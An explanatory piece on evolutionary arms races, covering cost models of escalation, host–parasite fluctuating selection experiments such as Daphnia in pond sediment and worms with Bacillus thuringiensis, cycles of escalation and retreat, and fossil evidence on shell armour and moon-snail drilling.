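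The comparison between the first two rows matters for the periwinkle because Corbett and Trussell found that the loss of body mass that came with thickening had almost disappeared by 2018. Body mass is only one possible cost of a thick shell. But if the total cost has fallen, then under the model the resting point has moved upward and shells should go on thickening for longer. A race that has stopped because of costs may therefore restart if the animals evolve a less costly way to build the same defence.

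### Costs that don't stop a race

The result depends on the square in the cost. Suppose instead that costs rise in a straight line, so that the prey pays *cu* and the predator pays *cv*. An extra unit then costs *c* no matter how much an animal already has, and both conditions for rest become

4*P*(1 − *P*) = *c*

When *c* = 0.5 and the two sides are evenly matched, a little more defence or attack is worth 1 per unit and costs 0.5, so selection favours an increase in both. Both rise together, so the sides stay evenly matched and the benefit and cost per unit stay the same. If the traits again move by a tenth of the gap between benefit and cost each generation, they reach 1 after 20 generations and 10 after 200, while half of all attacks succeed throughout.

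The condition does hold at two other points, where about 15% or 85% of attacks succeed, but neither is a resting point. At 15%, the prey has its best defence against that predator, but the predator would gain by slightly raising or lowering its level of attack. At 85%, the prey would gain by slightly raising or lowering its defence.

If *c* is 1 or more, arms never bring a net benefit and both sides stay at zero. If the cost per unit differs between the two sides, the race can stop only when at least one side has no arms, because stopping with both armed would require 4*P*(1 − *P*) to equal two different numbers at once. The race doesn't come to rest with both sides armed in any of these cases. That would require the cost of an extra unit to keep rising until it exceeds the benefit.

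If escalation continues on these terms, the prey eventually does worse than it would with no defence. By the time both traits reach 4, it loses 2 to predators and 2 to the cost of its defence, while undefended prey would lose about 3.93. Small reductions in defence would still be harmful, so gradual evolution would not reverse the race. But a mutation that removed the defence altogether would spread, and the predators' costly weapons would then be largely wasted. This is one way a race can turn into a cycle.

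Steeply rising costs can also fail to bring an arms race to rest if a small lead changes the chance of success too much. Suppose the cost is again squared with *c* = 1, but the chance of success depends twice as sharply on the difference, so that *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(2(*u* − *v*))). The same calculation now puts both traits at 2, where the prey loses 4 in total. Undefended prey again lose only 3.93, so this is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, even though small changes in defence would increase the prey's losses.

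*Arms races in evolution* (1983) concerns an extreme version of this problem, in which two animals compete for a resource and the more heavily armed one always wins. Each animal bears the cost of its arms whatever its opponent has. Earlier work had shown that no exact level of arms is evolutionarily stable in this game. If every animal has the same weapons, one with slightly larger weapons wins every contest at almost no extra cost. If weapons grow until they cost as much as the resource is worth, an animal with none does better than the rest. The animals in this game are rivals rather than predator and prey, but the same logic applies to any contest in which a tiny advantage settles the outcome.

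*Models and Data on Plant-Enemy Coevolution* (Bergelson, Dwyer and Emerson, 2001) cites an earlier review that found a statistically significant cost to plants in 56% of studies of resistance to disease and 29% of studies of resistance to plant-eating animals. Many other studies also suggested a cost, but not a statistically significant one. Where resistance had a cost, it reduced the plants' fitness by up to 20%.

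Bergelson and colleagues plotted fitness without enemies against the level of resistance for nine traits in wild plants such as jimsonweed and thale cress. Fitness generally fell as resistance increased. Where it fell across the whole range, it usually fell faster at higher levels, a pattern that favours a resting point. In several other cases, fitness was highest at an intermediate level of resistance. That should also help to hold a trait in place, since large increases would harm the plant whether or not it had enemies.

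This only weakly supports the view that costs stop races. The fitted curves often matched the data poorly. They also describe only the plants, whereas in the worked example the race stops only if the attacker's costs rise steeply too or something else limits the attack.

### When predator and prey numbers change

The worked example keeps the stake fixed at 4, but in nature what a snail stands to lose depends on the number of crabs. If half the crabs die, a snail is about half as likely to meet one, and its stake falls from 4 to 2. With *c* = 1 and attack still at 1, the best defence then drops from 1 to about 0.47. Poorly defended snails are easier to eat, so crabs multiply and the stake rises again. The traits and the populations can therefore rise and fall in response to each other, even when a fixed stake would have produced a resting point.

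Bergelson and colleagues describe several models that include these changes. One, by Sasaki and Godfray, covers insects and their parasitoids, other insects whose young develop inside a host and kill it. The host's chance of killing the parasitoid depends on the difference between resistance and virulence, and follows the same S-shaped curve as in the worked example. Each extra unit of resistance reduces the host's number of eggs by the same percentage, which is a straight-line cost on a logarithmic scale, where fitness effects add up. In this model, resistance and virulence can swing between low and high levels instead of settling.

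Costs that rise more steeply don't always prevent cycles. In another of the models, the cost rises with the cube of the prey's trait, and cycles can still occur. In a model of predator and prey body sizes, the prey's costs follow the same formula throughout, but the outcome depends on how many predators are born for each prey eaten. Between 0.05 and 0.098, both sizes settle. Between 0.098 and 0.148, they cycle if the prey reproduce fast enough. Above that range they settle again, at either of two pairs of sizes, depending on where they started.

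Nearly all the multi-gene and continuous-trait models that Bergelson and colleagues tabulate can cycle, but that doesn't mean most real arms races do. Many theorists built these models specifically to show that a race could continue without traits becoming infinitely large, so they had reason to look for cycles.

In 2010 Akihiko Mougi and Yoh Iwasa found that an arms race is more likely to reach a stable outcome when the prey's defence evolves faster than the predator's attack, and when defence is effective compared with attack. It is more likely to oscillate when the predator evolves faster.

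Van Velzen and Gaedke (2017), in *Disentangling eco-evolutionary dynamics of predator-prey coevolution*, varied the costs on both sides. Their model also uses the S-shaped curve. Defence slows the prey's population growth, and attack reduces the number of new predators that each meal supports. Both costs rise with the square of the trait on a logarithmic scale, much as in the worked example. Unlike the worked example, the model lets the numbers of predators and prey change along with the traits. Its outcomes depended more on how the two costs compared than on how large they were:

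| Costs | What happened |
|---|---|
| Both very high | Traits and populations settled |
| Attack much more costly than defence | The predator went extinct |
| Attack slightly cheaper than defence | Typically cycles, with predators most common when prey were rarest |
| Defence much more costly than attack | Usually small cycles, with defence always low |

In the last case, the system could also settle, but mainly when the populations would have been stable without evolution. So high costs on both sides brought the race to rest in this model, as we would expect from the worked example, but a high cost on one side alone often did not.

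Defence also swung widely when the predator adapted slowly. Undefended prey quickly became well defended, escaped and multiplied before the predator's attack caught up. When the predator adapted quickly, defence stayed fairly high throughout and varied less. Van Velzen and Gaedke found that the speed of the prey's adaptation had little influence on the type of cycle, although it could affect whether cycles occurred and whether the predator survived.

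These simulations show what can happen, but not how often. Van Velzen and Gaedke wanted to explain why cycles differ, so they excluded from their final analysis any set of simulations that didn't contain both main types of cycle.

Experiments with algae and rotifers, the microscopic animals that eat them, also give mixed results on whether evolution stabilises populations. Cortez (2018) compares two of these systems. In one, the populations reached a steady state when the algae had little genetic variation, and more variation caused cycles. In the other, more variation made the populations more stable. The algae's defences evolved in both systems, whether variation was high or low.

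A third species can upset a predator–prey pair that has settled. *Coevolution in a One Predator–Two Prey System* (Mougi, 2010) models the arrival of a second prey species. If the newcomer is poorly defended, its defence tends to become even weaker, and the populations become more stable. If its defence is close to that of the resident prey, the newcomer may evolve a stronger one. The resident's defence may then suddenly stop evolving while the populations become less stable.

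### One-sided interactions

All these models deal with a few species at most, whereas Van Valen's hypothesis was about whole communities. Stenseth and Maynard Smith had left open which communities would keep evolving. In *Asymmetric ecological conditions favor Red-Queen type of continued evolution over stasis* (2016), Nordbotten and Stenseth found that evolution mostly stops when interactions are symmetric, meaning that any two species affect each other in the same way. When interactions are asymmetric, evolution may stop or continue, and it becomes more likely to continue as the asymmetry increases. Predation is asymmetric because the predator gains and the prey loses. Competition is asymmetric if one species harms the other more.

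Asymmetric arms races can come to rest. The worked example settles even though it is completely asymmetric, with the predator gaining whatever the prey loses in an attack. *Evolution to alternative levels of stable diversity leaves areas of niche space unexplored* describes a model of asymmetric competition in which each species has two traits. Most randomly chosen settings led to a stable community, while others led to endless cycles. Models with more traits can also produce chaos, meaning change that never settles or repeats.

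Mahadevan and Fisher (2024), in *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models*, studied communities of many competing microbial strains. They started with a community whose populations had settled, then added a new strain with randomly chosen interactions. The new strain either failed or established itself, sometimes driving others extinct, and extinct strains never returned. Mahadevan and Fisher let the populations settle again before adding another strain, and repeated this thousands of times.

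The crucial factor was how reciprocal the interactions were. In one version of the model, Mahadevan and Fisher measured this by the correlation between strain A's effect on strain B and B's effect on A. A correlation of 1 means the two effects always match. At 0 they are unrelated, and below 0 an interaction that helps one strain tends to harm the other, as with predators and prey.

When the correlation was below about 0.65, new strains kept replacing old ones indefinitely, and it became no harder for a newcomer to succeed. Above 0.65, a few strains came to make up a large share of the community. These "oligarchs" were still replaced, but less and less often, as it became harder for new strains to establish themselves. In versions where strains interacted by consuming shared resources, any departure from perfect reciprocity was enough to keep the turnover going.

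Perfect reciprocity slows evolution because every successful newcomer must increase the same quantity, and the higher that quantity gets, the fewer newcomers can raise it further. Without reciprocity there may be no such quantity. Strain B can displace A, and C can displace B, and by then the community may have changed so much that A could succeed again.

A crab and a snail might still reach a resting point even though their interaction is far from reciprocal. Unlike them, the strains in this model compete without attacking one another, and each newcomer differs considerably from the strains already present. A newcomer can also succeed in many ways, while the snail in the worked example can change only one trait. Costs are more likely to stop the evolution of a single trait, such as shell thickness, than all evolution between two species that can affect each other in many ways.

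Mahadevan and Fisher also tracked the strains' general ability to grow, whichever other strains were present. In the communities that never settled, the average of this ability rose for a long time and then levelled off, while strains continued to replace one another. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment in which bacteria and viruses behaved similarly. Periwinkle shells could likewise settle at a constant average thickness while the snails continued to evolve in other ways.

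## The view that attackers and defenders go round in cycles

On this view, many contests go round in cycles rather than settling or escalating forever. A population can keep evolving without any change in its average strength if different types take turns being common.

The cycles can take two forms. Under fluctuating selection, the shares of different types rise and fall, but no type is better armed than another. In a cycle of escalation and retreat, the defence gets stronger and later weakens. Biologists have much better evidence for fluctuating selection, and most of it comes from parasites and their hosts.

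### How a common type loses its advantage

Suppose hosts come in two types, A and B, and parasites in two types, *a* and *b*. An *a* parasite can infect only A hosts, and a *b* parasite only B hosts. Each host meets one parasite per generation. An infected host leaves half as many offspring as an uninfected one, and a parasite that infects a host leaves twice as many as one that fails. The total numbers of hosts and parasites stay the same, so only each type's share changes.

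At the start, 70% of hosts are type A and the parasites are evenly split, so both types of host are equally likely to be infected. But an *a* parasite meets a host it can infect 70% of the time, and a *b* parasite only 30% of the time, so *a* parasites leave an average of 1.7 offspring and *b* parasites 1.3. In the next generation, 57% of parasites are type *a*. A hosts now do slightly worse than B hosts, so the share of A hosts begins to fall.

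| Generation | Hosts of type A | Parasites of type *a* | Host type leaving more offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | Neither |
| 5 | 51% | 75% | B |
| 11 | 20% | 43% | A |
| 16 | 53% | 15% | A |
| 22 | 90% | 56% | B |

By generation 5 the hosts are almost evenly split, but three-quarters of the parasites are type *a*, because A hosts had been more common until then. A hosts therefore keep declining well past the halfway point. The *a* parasites become scarce enough for A hosts to recover only once A hosts are rare. The cycle continues because the parasites respond to the hosts with a delay.

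An A host in generation 22 is no better defended than one in generation 0. It still resists *b* parasites but not *a* parasites. The share of infected hosts keeps rising above a half and falling below it, with no lasting gain for either species.

(The swings get wider in this example, from a peak of 70% to a peak of 90%. Under other rules they stay the same size or shrink, which affects how long a cycle can last.)

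The example assumes that each parasite can infect only one type of host. Geneticists call this a matching-alleles system (an allele is a variant of a gene). The main alternative is a gene-for-gene system, in which a single allele can widen the range of hosts a parasite infects or the range of parasites a host resists. *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution* (Gómez, Ashby and Buckling, 2015) explains that a matching system tends to produce fluctuating selection and a gene-for-gene system an arms race. But a gene-for-gene system can fluctuate too if having a wide range reduces survival or reproduction in other ways.

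### Testing hosts against parasites from other times

Biologists usually look for fluctuating selection with a time-shift experiment, in which they expose hosts to parasites from earlier, the same and later times. They can do this with organisms that survive freezing or lie dormant for years.

The Molecular Ecologist's *It takes all the sequencing you can do, just to keep up* gives different predictions for arms races and fluctuating selection. In an arms race, hosts should resist parasites from their past well and parasites from their future badly. Under fluctuating selection, their resistance to parasites from their own time should differ from their resistance to both past and future parasites.

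In the two-type example, samples that cover only part of a cycle can make the hosts seem to be steadily building up resistance. The parasites of generation 5 can infect 60% of the hosts from generation 0, 50% of those from their own generation and 35% of those from generation 11. But they can infect 70% of the hosts from generation 22, when type A is common again.

### Water fleas from a Belgian pond

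Some of the best evidence from nature comes from the mud of a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium. The mud holds dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and dormant spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that stops infected water fleas from reproducing. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues cut two sediment cores into 2-centimetre layers, each covering two to four years. The oldest layer was up to 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

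Parasites from the same layer infected 65% of the water fleas on average. Parasites from the layer below infected 55%, and those from the layer above infected 57%. In a simple arms race, the later parasites, from the layer above, should have infected the most. The parasites seem to have adapted to the water fleas of their own time, then lost that adaptation within a few years as the hosts changed.

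Parasites from the same layer did better than older ones at 10 of the 13 depths tested, and better than younger ones at 11. The difference was statistically significant in the experiment that used three parasite samples per layer, but not in the one that used a single sample. Decaestecker and colleagues attribute the non-significant result to the large variation among parasites, which a single sample can't represent.

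They also simulated a matching system. When they compared single generations, parasites from the near future infected the most hosts because they had had time to catch up. When they averaged over roughly as many generations as a layer of mud contains, parasites from the same period as the hosts did best, as in the pond. With still more averaging, the cycles were no longer visible. An earlier study at another site compared samples one year apart and found no sign of coevolution. So a negative result may only mean that the samples were too close together or too far apart in time.

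The parasites' ability to infect showed no net change over the years, but later parasites produced more spores and reduced the water fleas' reproduction more severely. A host's susceptibility to a disease can therefore rise and fall in cycles while the disease itself gets steadily worse.

Field biologists have also followed such changes as they happened. In *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, Dybdahl and Lively tracked clones of a New Zealand freshwater snail and its parasitic worms over five years. They reported evidence that rare clones had an advantage and that selection lagged behind changes in the snails. Viruses on horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and less able to infect those from four months earlier, according to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*.

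### Worms and a toxic bacterium

A pond contains many other species that might affect the result. In *The genomic basis of Red Queen dynamics during rapid reciprocal host–pathogen coevolution*, Papkou, Guzella and colleagues (2018) excluded them by working in the laboratory with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which can kill it. They started 16 populations of 3,000 genetically varied worms each, infected them all with a single strain of the bacterium, and let both species evolve through 23 transfers of about one worm generation each. In control populations, each species evolved without the other. The researchers froze samples along the way.

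They then thawed worms from transfer 10 and infected them with bacteria from transfers 1, 10 and 23. In 10 of the 16 populations, the bacteria from transfer 10 reduced the worms' egg-laying the most. If timing made no difference, we would expect this in about five. Bacteria from transfer 10 also harmed worms from transfer 10 more than earlier or later worms. A second test, with slightly different transfers and 12 of the populations, gave a similar result.

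The bacteria's genes fit this pattern. The gene for an important toxin is on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a cell can hold in several copies. Selection favoured more copies in the first half of the experiment and fewer in the second.

The genetic changes in the worms don't fit a cycle. If worm types had cycled, some gene variants should have spread in the first half of the experiment and declined in the second, or the reverse. Papkou and colleagues found 9,397 sites in the genome with signs of selection in the first half and 441 in the second, but none where selection had changed direction. Different worm populations may have responded through different genes later on, which would be hard to detect by looking for changes they all shared.

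The worms and bacteria had also made some lasting progress. Worms that had evolved with the bacteria laid more eggs than their ancestors when both were exposed to the original strain, and the evolved bacteria outcompeted that strain inside worms. The experiment is good evidence for rapid coevolution with one reversal, but weaker evidence for a continuing cycle, because 23 transfers gave time for only about one rise and fall. The number of toxin genes is also a quantity, like the thickness of a shell, so its rise and fall may be closer to escalation and retreat than to locks and keys.

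### When an arms race turns into fluctuating selection

Early laboratory experiments with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and its viruses suggested that coevolution ends quickly. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that it lasted between half a round and one and a half rounds, where a full round is new resistance in the bacteria followed by a virus that overcomes it. The bacteria usually changed the surface molecules that the viruses attach to, and the viruses then failed to evolve a way to infect them. Coevolution can continue in cycles only if the parasite can respond to every type of host that becomes common.

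The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus phi-2 can keep coevolving for much longer. As the first section described, their escalation gave way to a turnover of types. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* reports that the experiment ran for sixty rounds. A shorter experiment would probably have shown only the arms race.

A lack of useful mutations does not seem to explain why both sides stopped escalating. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* points out that some populations contained bacteria that resisted every virus in the tests, or viruses that could infect every bacterium, yet these types did not take over. The original report, *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), attributes the slowdown to the growing fitness disadvantage of resisting or infecting a wide range of opponents. It also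 suggests that arms races may generally end this way, since biologists have found such disadvantages in many other species.

That explanation resembles the previous section's account of resting points, where the drawbacks of escalating further stop it. But in *Pseudomonas* the drawbacks stopped only the increase in range. A bacterium could still gain by resisting a different set of viruses with about the same drawbacks, so selection continued to favour whichever bacteria the viruses were worst at infecting.

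In soil, the same pair fluctuated from the start. Gómez and Angus Buckling grew the bacteria and viruses in soil containing other microbes, and found that bacteria resisted the viruses of their own time better than past or future ones. As Waters, in *Evolution outside the lab*, reports, bacteria in test tubes kept their old resistance as they evolved more, but those in soil lost resistance to the earlier virus while resisting the current one. (Here the hosts did best in the present, whereas in the Belgian pond the parasites did. Either result can come from a cycle, depending on which side is ahead.)

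Gómez and Buckling thought that resistance reduced bacteria's fitness too much in soil for them to evolve broad resistance. Experiments in laboratory media support this explanation. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues gave bacteria and viruses more nutrients, and coevolution shifted away from fluctuating selection.

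Scarce nutrients don't seem to be the whole explanation. When Gómez and colleagues added nutrients to soil in 2015, the contest continued to fluctuate rather than return to an arms race. They also left some soil undisturbed, mixed some once a day, and shook some continually in water, with six coevolving populations under each treatment. Selection fluctuated in the undisturbed and daily-mixed soil, but in the soil shaken in water, resistance and infectivity both rose throughout the 14 days.

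Their explanation is that shaking makes bacteria and viruses meet more often, so broad resistance becomes more valuable. In their simulations, mixing could turn fluctuating selection in the hosts into an arms race, but it never turned an arms race into fluctuating selection. This fits the worked example in the previous section, where a larger stake raises the level of arms at which a race stops.

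But the experiment ran for only two weeks. Since the sixty-round contest also began as an arms race, the populations in the shaken bottles might have begun to fluctuate later.

The answer can even depend on the scale biologists look at. Brockhurst and colleagues describe wild flax and the rust fungus that infects it. Across a large region, more resistant flax populations tend to have more infective rusts, which looks like an arms race that has gone further in some places than in others. Within a single population over a few years, resistance and infectivity seem to fluctuate.

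### Cycles of escalation and retreat

We can't learn much from fluctuating selection about a defence that works to some extent against every attacker, such as a thick shell. Such a defence can cycle only if its level rises and falls.

In 1995 Dieckmann, Marrow and Law published a model of how this might happen. Dieckmann reprinted it in *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution* (1997). A predator and its prey each have one trait, such as body size. Without predators, an intermediate size would be best for the prey. A predator is best at catching prey of a certain size relative to its own. Now and then an animal is born slightly larger or smaller than its parent. If its size is an advantage, its descendants replace the existing type. The numbers of both species also change.

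In rough outline, the cycle starts when predators are good at catching prey of the current size. Larger prey may then escape more often and spread. This favours larger predators, so both species evolve to be larger. Once the predators have caught up, the prey's large size is a disadvantage that no longer protects them. Smaller prey then spread, and the predators evolve to be smaller too.

Both sizes stay within a limited range throughout, so endless evolution doesn't need the unlimited traits that Rosenzweig, Brown and Vincent had thought necessary.

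In the model, the predator can go extinct, both species' sizes can settle, or the sizes can cycle. Cycles need an intermediate number of new predators for each prey eaten. If the number is too low, predators are too weak a threat to push the prey away from their best size. If it is too high, predators can live well enough without following the prey's changes in size. The prey must also evolve fast enough that the predators don't catch up.

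When Dieckmann, Marrow and Law added chance events and let several sizes coexist in each population, the cycles became less regular but continued, as long as mutations were not too large.

The requirement for fast-evolving prey is the opposite of Mougi and Iwasa's 2010 finding that cycles were more likely when the predator evolved faster. The models rest on different assumptions, so neither gives a general rule about which species has to evolve faster.

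The 1995 model is also a better guide to body size than to armour. Its prey can escape by becoming either larger or smaller, whereas a thinner shell never makes a snail harder to crush. *A host-pathogen coevolution model. Part I* (Alfaro, Lavigne and Roques, 2024) gives host and pathogen two traits each, and the pathogen can chase the host in a circle around the host's best combination of traits. This circular chase also requires more than one direction of escape. When more defence is always safer, only costs or other selection against extreme traits can make defence decline, as in the model by Nuismer and colleagues.

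The usual example among real species is wild parsnip and the parsnip webworm, a caterpillar that specialises on it. The plant makes defensive chemicals, and the caterpillar counters them. According to Brockhurst and colleagues, some of these chemicals and counterdefences show patterns consistent with cycles of escalation and retreat.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Populations with different levels of toxin may be at different stages of a cycle, but they may also be in arms races that have escalated to different degrees and will never reverse. Some plants could also have less toxin because webworms are scarce where they grow. To show that plants retreat, biologists would need measurements over time in which toxin levels fell while webworms remained common, and the webworms' ability to cope with the toxin then fell too.

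### What can end a cycle

In the two-type example, type B falls to 10% of hosts by generation 22. That is 100,000 animals in a population of a million, but only five in a population of 50. If those five happen to die before breeding, type B disappears, the *b* parasites have nothing to infect, and the cycle ends.

Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020), in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, simulated individual hosts and parasites in several models of a two-type matching system and recorded the time until any type disappeared. Types disappeared sooner when the total numbers of hosts and parasites could change than when those totals stayed fixed. Many classic models of cycles keep the totals fixed, so they may overstate how long cycles last.

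Competition among all the hosts made the swings in each type's share shrink. In very large populations, the swings shrank until the shares stopped changing. In medium-sized populations, the smaller swings kept types from becoming dangerously rare, so the cycles lasted longer.

Mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction) can bring back a lost type, so Schenk and colleagues don't conclude that cycles must die out. But they note that biologists have rarely observed more than a few swings in a row, because the work is laborious. Most of what we know about long-term cycles comes from theory.

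Some evidence suggests that these contests can last. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (2024) reports that a University of Basel group led by Dieter Ebert, who also worked on the Belgian pond, found that hosts and parasites can adapt to each other continuously for many millions of years. If so, chance does not always remove the necessary variety. But no one can count individual swings over such a period, and a contest that old may have changed its form many times.

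A more recent objection is that competition can end the cycles even when no type is lost. Costa, Czuppon and Forien (2026), in *Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction*, modelled two types of prey, each with a matching type of predator. Let *n*₀ and *n*₁ be the numbers of the two prey types, and *h*₀ and *h*₁ the numbers of their predators. With invented values for the rates, the growth per head of the first pair is

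prey: 1 − (*n*₀ + *n*₁) − *h*₀

predator: 0.5 − (*h*₀ + *h*₁) + *n*₀

The brackets represent competition. Each prey animal competes with all other prey, and each predator with all other predators, whatever their type. The last term represents predation, which occurs only between matching types. The equations for the second pair are the same with the types exchanged.

All growth stops when each prey type numbers 0.3 and each predator type 0.4 (in thousands, say). For the prey, 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0, and for the predators, 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0. Costa and colleagues proved that the populations approach such a balance whenever one exists and all four types are present at the start. Without competition, such models typically cycle for ever. Competition damps the swings because every swing in the types also disturbs the total numbers, and competition pushes the totals back.

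The numbers can still cycle before they settle. If one type of prey and one type of predator begin as rare mutants, each invades in turn, much as in the two-type example. When all four types can coexist, the invasions come faster and faster until all four are common, and then the numbers settle. Costa and colleagues proved this last step for a slightly modified version of the model. With other rates, the predators or the prey die out.

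This is a serious problem for the claim that matching alone guarantees endless cycles, since animals of the same species nearly always compete. But it doesn't show that most real cycles are temporary. The model has only two types on each side, which differ only in which opponent they match. Natural populations have many types, and mutation can produce new ones that upset the balance. Small swings in the model also barely disturb the totals, so they fade slowly. A real population could be disturbed again long before it settled.

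### Whether a cycle counts as a race that has stopped

Dawkins and Krebs described cycling as having no stable end, but Dieckmann, Marrow and Law later listed "cyclic endings" among the endpoints of an arms race. Both descriptions are reasonable, because escalation can stop while coevolution continues.

Under fluctuating selection, the overall level of defence may stay the same for as long as the cycle lasts, but it would be misleading to call the race finished. Each host type is safe only while it is rare, and a population that stopped changing would soon be full of hosts that the parasites could infect. The race has stopped escalating, but both sides still have to evolve to avoid losing ground.

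In a cycle of escalation and retreat, the level of defence keeps changing, so the defence is not settled on any measure. It can look settled, though, if biologists observe it near a peak or a trough, where the level changes slowly. The balance in the 2026 model does count as a stop, because the share of each type stays constant while the predators go on killing prey.

Fluctuating selection in shell thickness is unlikely in the periwinkle, because a claw that can crush a thick shell can also crush a thin one. Shells could still become thinner again if the disadvantages of a thick shell came to outweigh its protection. So far the evidence is against this, because thickening now reduces the snails' body mass so little that they have less to gain from thinner shells.

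## Whether shells, large size and refuges can outgrow attack

A periwinkle's shell would protect the snail almost as well as an unbreakable one if breaking it took so long that a crab did better to eat something else. Many arms races could stop with the prey well protected if defences often become that good. But if enemies always catch up, the pressure will continue, as the first of the three views predicts.

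Vermeij (2002), in *Evolution in the Consumer Age*, argues that predators have the long-term advantage, especially in their senses, movement and the force they can apply. In Vermeij's view, escalation favours prey only in passive defences, such as armour, large body size and toxicity (covered in the next section), which work without the prey having to outrun or outfight the attacker. Prey that are highly vulnerable at every stage of an attack survive only where they rarely meet predators.

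### Why a shell might differ from speed

In a chase, predator and prey both depend on muscles, senses and energy, so whatever lets the prey run faster, such as richer food, can let the predator run faster too. A shell is different because the attacker has to spend time getting through it on every attack, while the animal inside does nothing.

Moon snails live in sand on the sea floor. They wrap a clam or another snail in their large foot and drill through its shell over several hours or days. *Evolution of the Naticid Gastropod Predator-Prey System* (Kelley and Hansen, 1993) describes laboratory trials in which the snails' choice of prey could be predicted by weighing the amount of flesh inside the shell against the drilling time, which depends on the shell's thickness.

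Suppose that every clam contains 100 units of food and that a moon snail drills 0.02 millimetres an hour. A clam with a 1-millimetre shell takes 50 hours to drill, and one with a 2-millimetre shell takes 100. If the snail needs 40 hours to find each thin clam, a diet of thin clams provides 100 units every 90 hours, or 1.11 an hour. A thick clam provides only 1 unit per hour of drilling, so a snail that comes across one should leave it and keep searching. The same is true of any clam with a shell thicker than 1.8 millimetres.

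An even thicker shell would add no protection against these moon snails. If building shell takes resources the prey could use elsewhere, thickness should settle just above 1.8 millimetres. Moon snails would also gain nothing from drilling thick shells better, because they would not attack them.

But the thick clams could stop being safe in two ways. If thin clams became scarcer and took 60 hours to find, eating only thin clams would bring just 0.91 units an hour, and thick clams would be worth drilling. Moon snails might also evolve to drill twice as fast, since that would help them eat thin clams. Thin clams would then bring 1.54 units an hour, but 2-millimetre clams would bring 2, so a clam would need a shell thicker than 2.6 millimetres to be safe again.

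In the second case, the moon snail drills twice as fast, but the clam's shell has to be only 44% thicker because the snail still spends as long searching. Prey that had been just fast enough to outrun a predator would have to double their speed if the predator doubled its own. This difference is one reason passive defences might favour the prey, although the clam still has to thicken its shell.

### Armour that has lasted

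Turtles have had complete shells for more than 200 million years, but their armour may not have settled that long ago, because a basic design can last while its thickness and strength change. A design can also last because the relevant enemy is rare. *An asynchronous Mesozoic marine revolution* draws on 34,823 sea urchins from the Middle Jurassic to the present, and finds that predation on them intensified in the Cenozoic, the era after the Mesozoic. A sea urchin skeleton that stayed the same throughout the Jurassic and Cretaceous would therefore be little evidence of its strength against later predators.

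Turritellids, a family of snails with tall, narrow shells, are a more useful case because moon snails attacked them heavily for tens of millions of years. Kelley and Hansen discuss an earlier suggestion that turritellid armour evolved quickly in the Cretaceous and then changed little throughout the Cenozoic, which would make it a settled defence.

Such armour would not have made the turritellids safe. In Kelley and Hansen's samples, only 1.3% of the holes that moon snails began in turritellids were incomplete. That share rose over time, mostly between the Paleocene and the Eocene, the first two epochs of the Cenozoic. So either the armour changed more than the suggestion implies, or something else about the turritellids or their attackers changed.

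Moon snails also heavily attacked two families of clams, corbulids and lucinids, which differed greatly in how well they resisted. About 17% of attempted holes in corbulids were incomplete. Anderson, Geary and colleagues note in *A comparative study of naticid gastropod predation* that researchers have attributed the low success of attacks on corbulids to layers of conchiolin, an organic material, within the shell. Among lucinid species with any incomplete holes, only 3.5% of holes were incomplete, and lucinids showed no improvement over time.

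Kelley and Hansen expected that a group under heavy attack for so long would improve its defences, retreat to a refuge or die out. Lucinids seem to have done none of these in the period they studied. Two lucinid species account for over a quarter of the completed holes in clams from one late Eocene formation. A lineage can evidently last a long time without armour that stops its main predator, perhaps because enough of its members breed before they die.

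Miocene clams from around Chesapeake Bay provide better evidence that armour can deter attack. As shells thickened in five common genera, moon snails drilled a smaller share of the clams in each.

Armour also varies with the strength of local enemies. *A bottom-up perspective on ecosystem change in Mesozoic oceans* describes Vermeij's observation that crabs have stronger claws and snails have thicker shells in the tropical Indo-Pacific than in the western Atlantic. If armour had outgrown attack in both oceans, we would have less reason to expect this match.

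Armour takes material and energy to build, and it probably also reduces mobility. Kelley and Hansen contrast two kinds of clam that moon snails seldom drill. *Limopsis* has a fairly thick shell, while *Nuculana* has a noticeably thin one but burrows actively. The clams that moon snails preferred were generally slow burrowers that could do little to escape once found.

### Growing too large to attack

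An animal can also grow too large for its enemy to attack successfully. Crabs could not crush the largest Lake Tanganyika snails, for example. Reaching that size takes food and time, and the animal remains vulnerable while it grows.

Growth can make a clam a more attractive target for moon snails until it is too large for them to handle. As a clam of a given species grows, the amount of flesh inside usually increases faster than the thickness of its shell, so a snail gets more food for each hour of drilling.

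Predators can grow too, as drilling predators did over the fossil record, so a size that was once safe for prey may not have stayed safe.

Brachiopods provide evidence that a whole group can lose this kind of protection. *The demise of large tropical brachiopods and the Mesozoic marine revolution* (Harper and Peck, 2024) compares the largest specimens of two brachiopod orders, the terebratulides and the rhynchonellides, from shallow Jurassic seas with the largest from water less than 80 metres deep today.

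| Order | Shallow tropical seas, Jurassic | Shallow tropical seas, today | Deeper tropical water, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terebratulides | 67 mm | 26.6 mm | 57.6 mm |
| Rhynchonellides | 58.1 mm | 15.8 mm | About 30 mm |

(The modern shallow figure for terebratulides covers latitudes up to 25° and leaves out a species from Namibia. The one for rhynchonellides rests on only two records.)

Large brachiopods, including a Chilean species more than 90 millimetres long, still live in shallow water outside the tropics. They are missing where shell-crushing predators are thought to be most active. The same change took place in both orders, and separately in two branches of the terebratulides that had split before the Jurassic, so a peculiarity of one lineage is unlikely to explain it.

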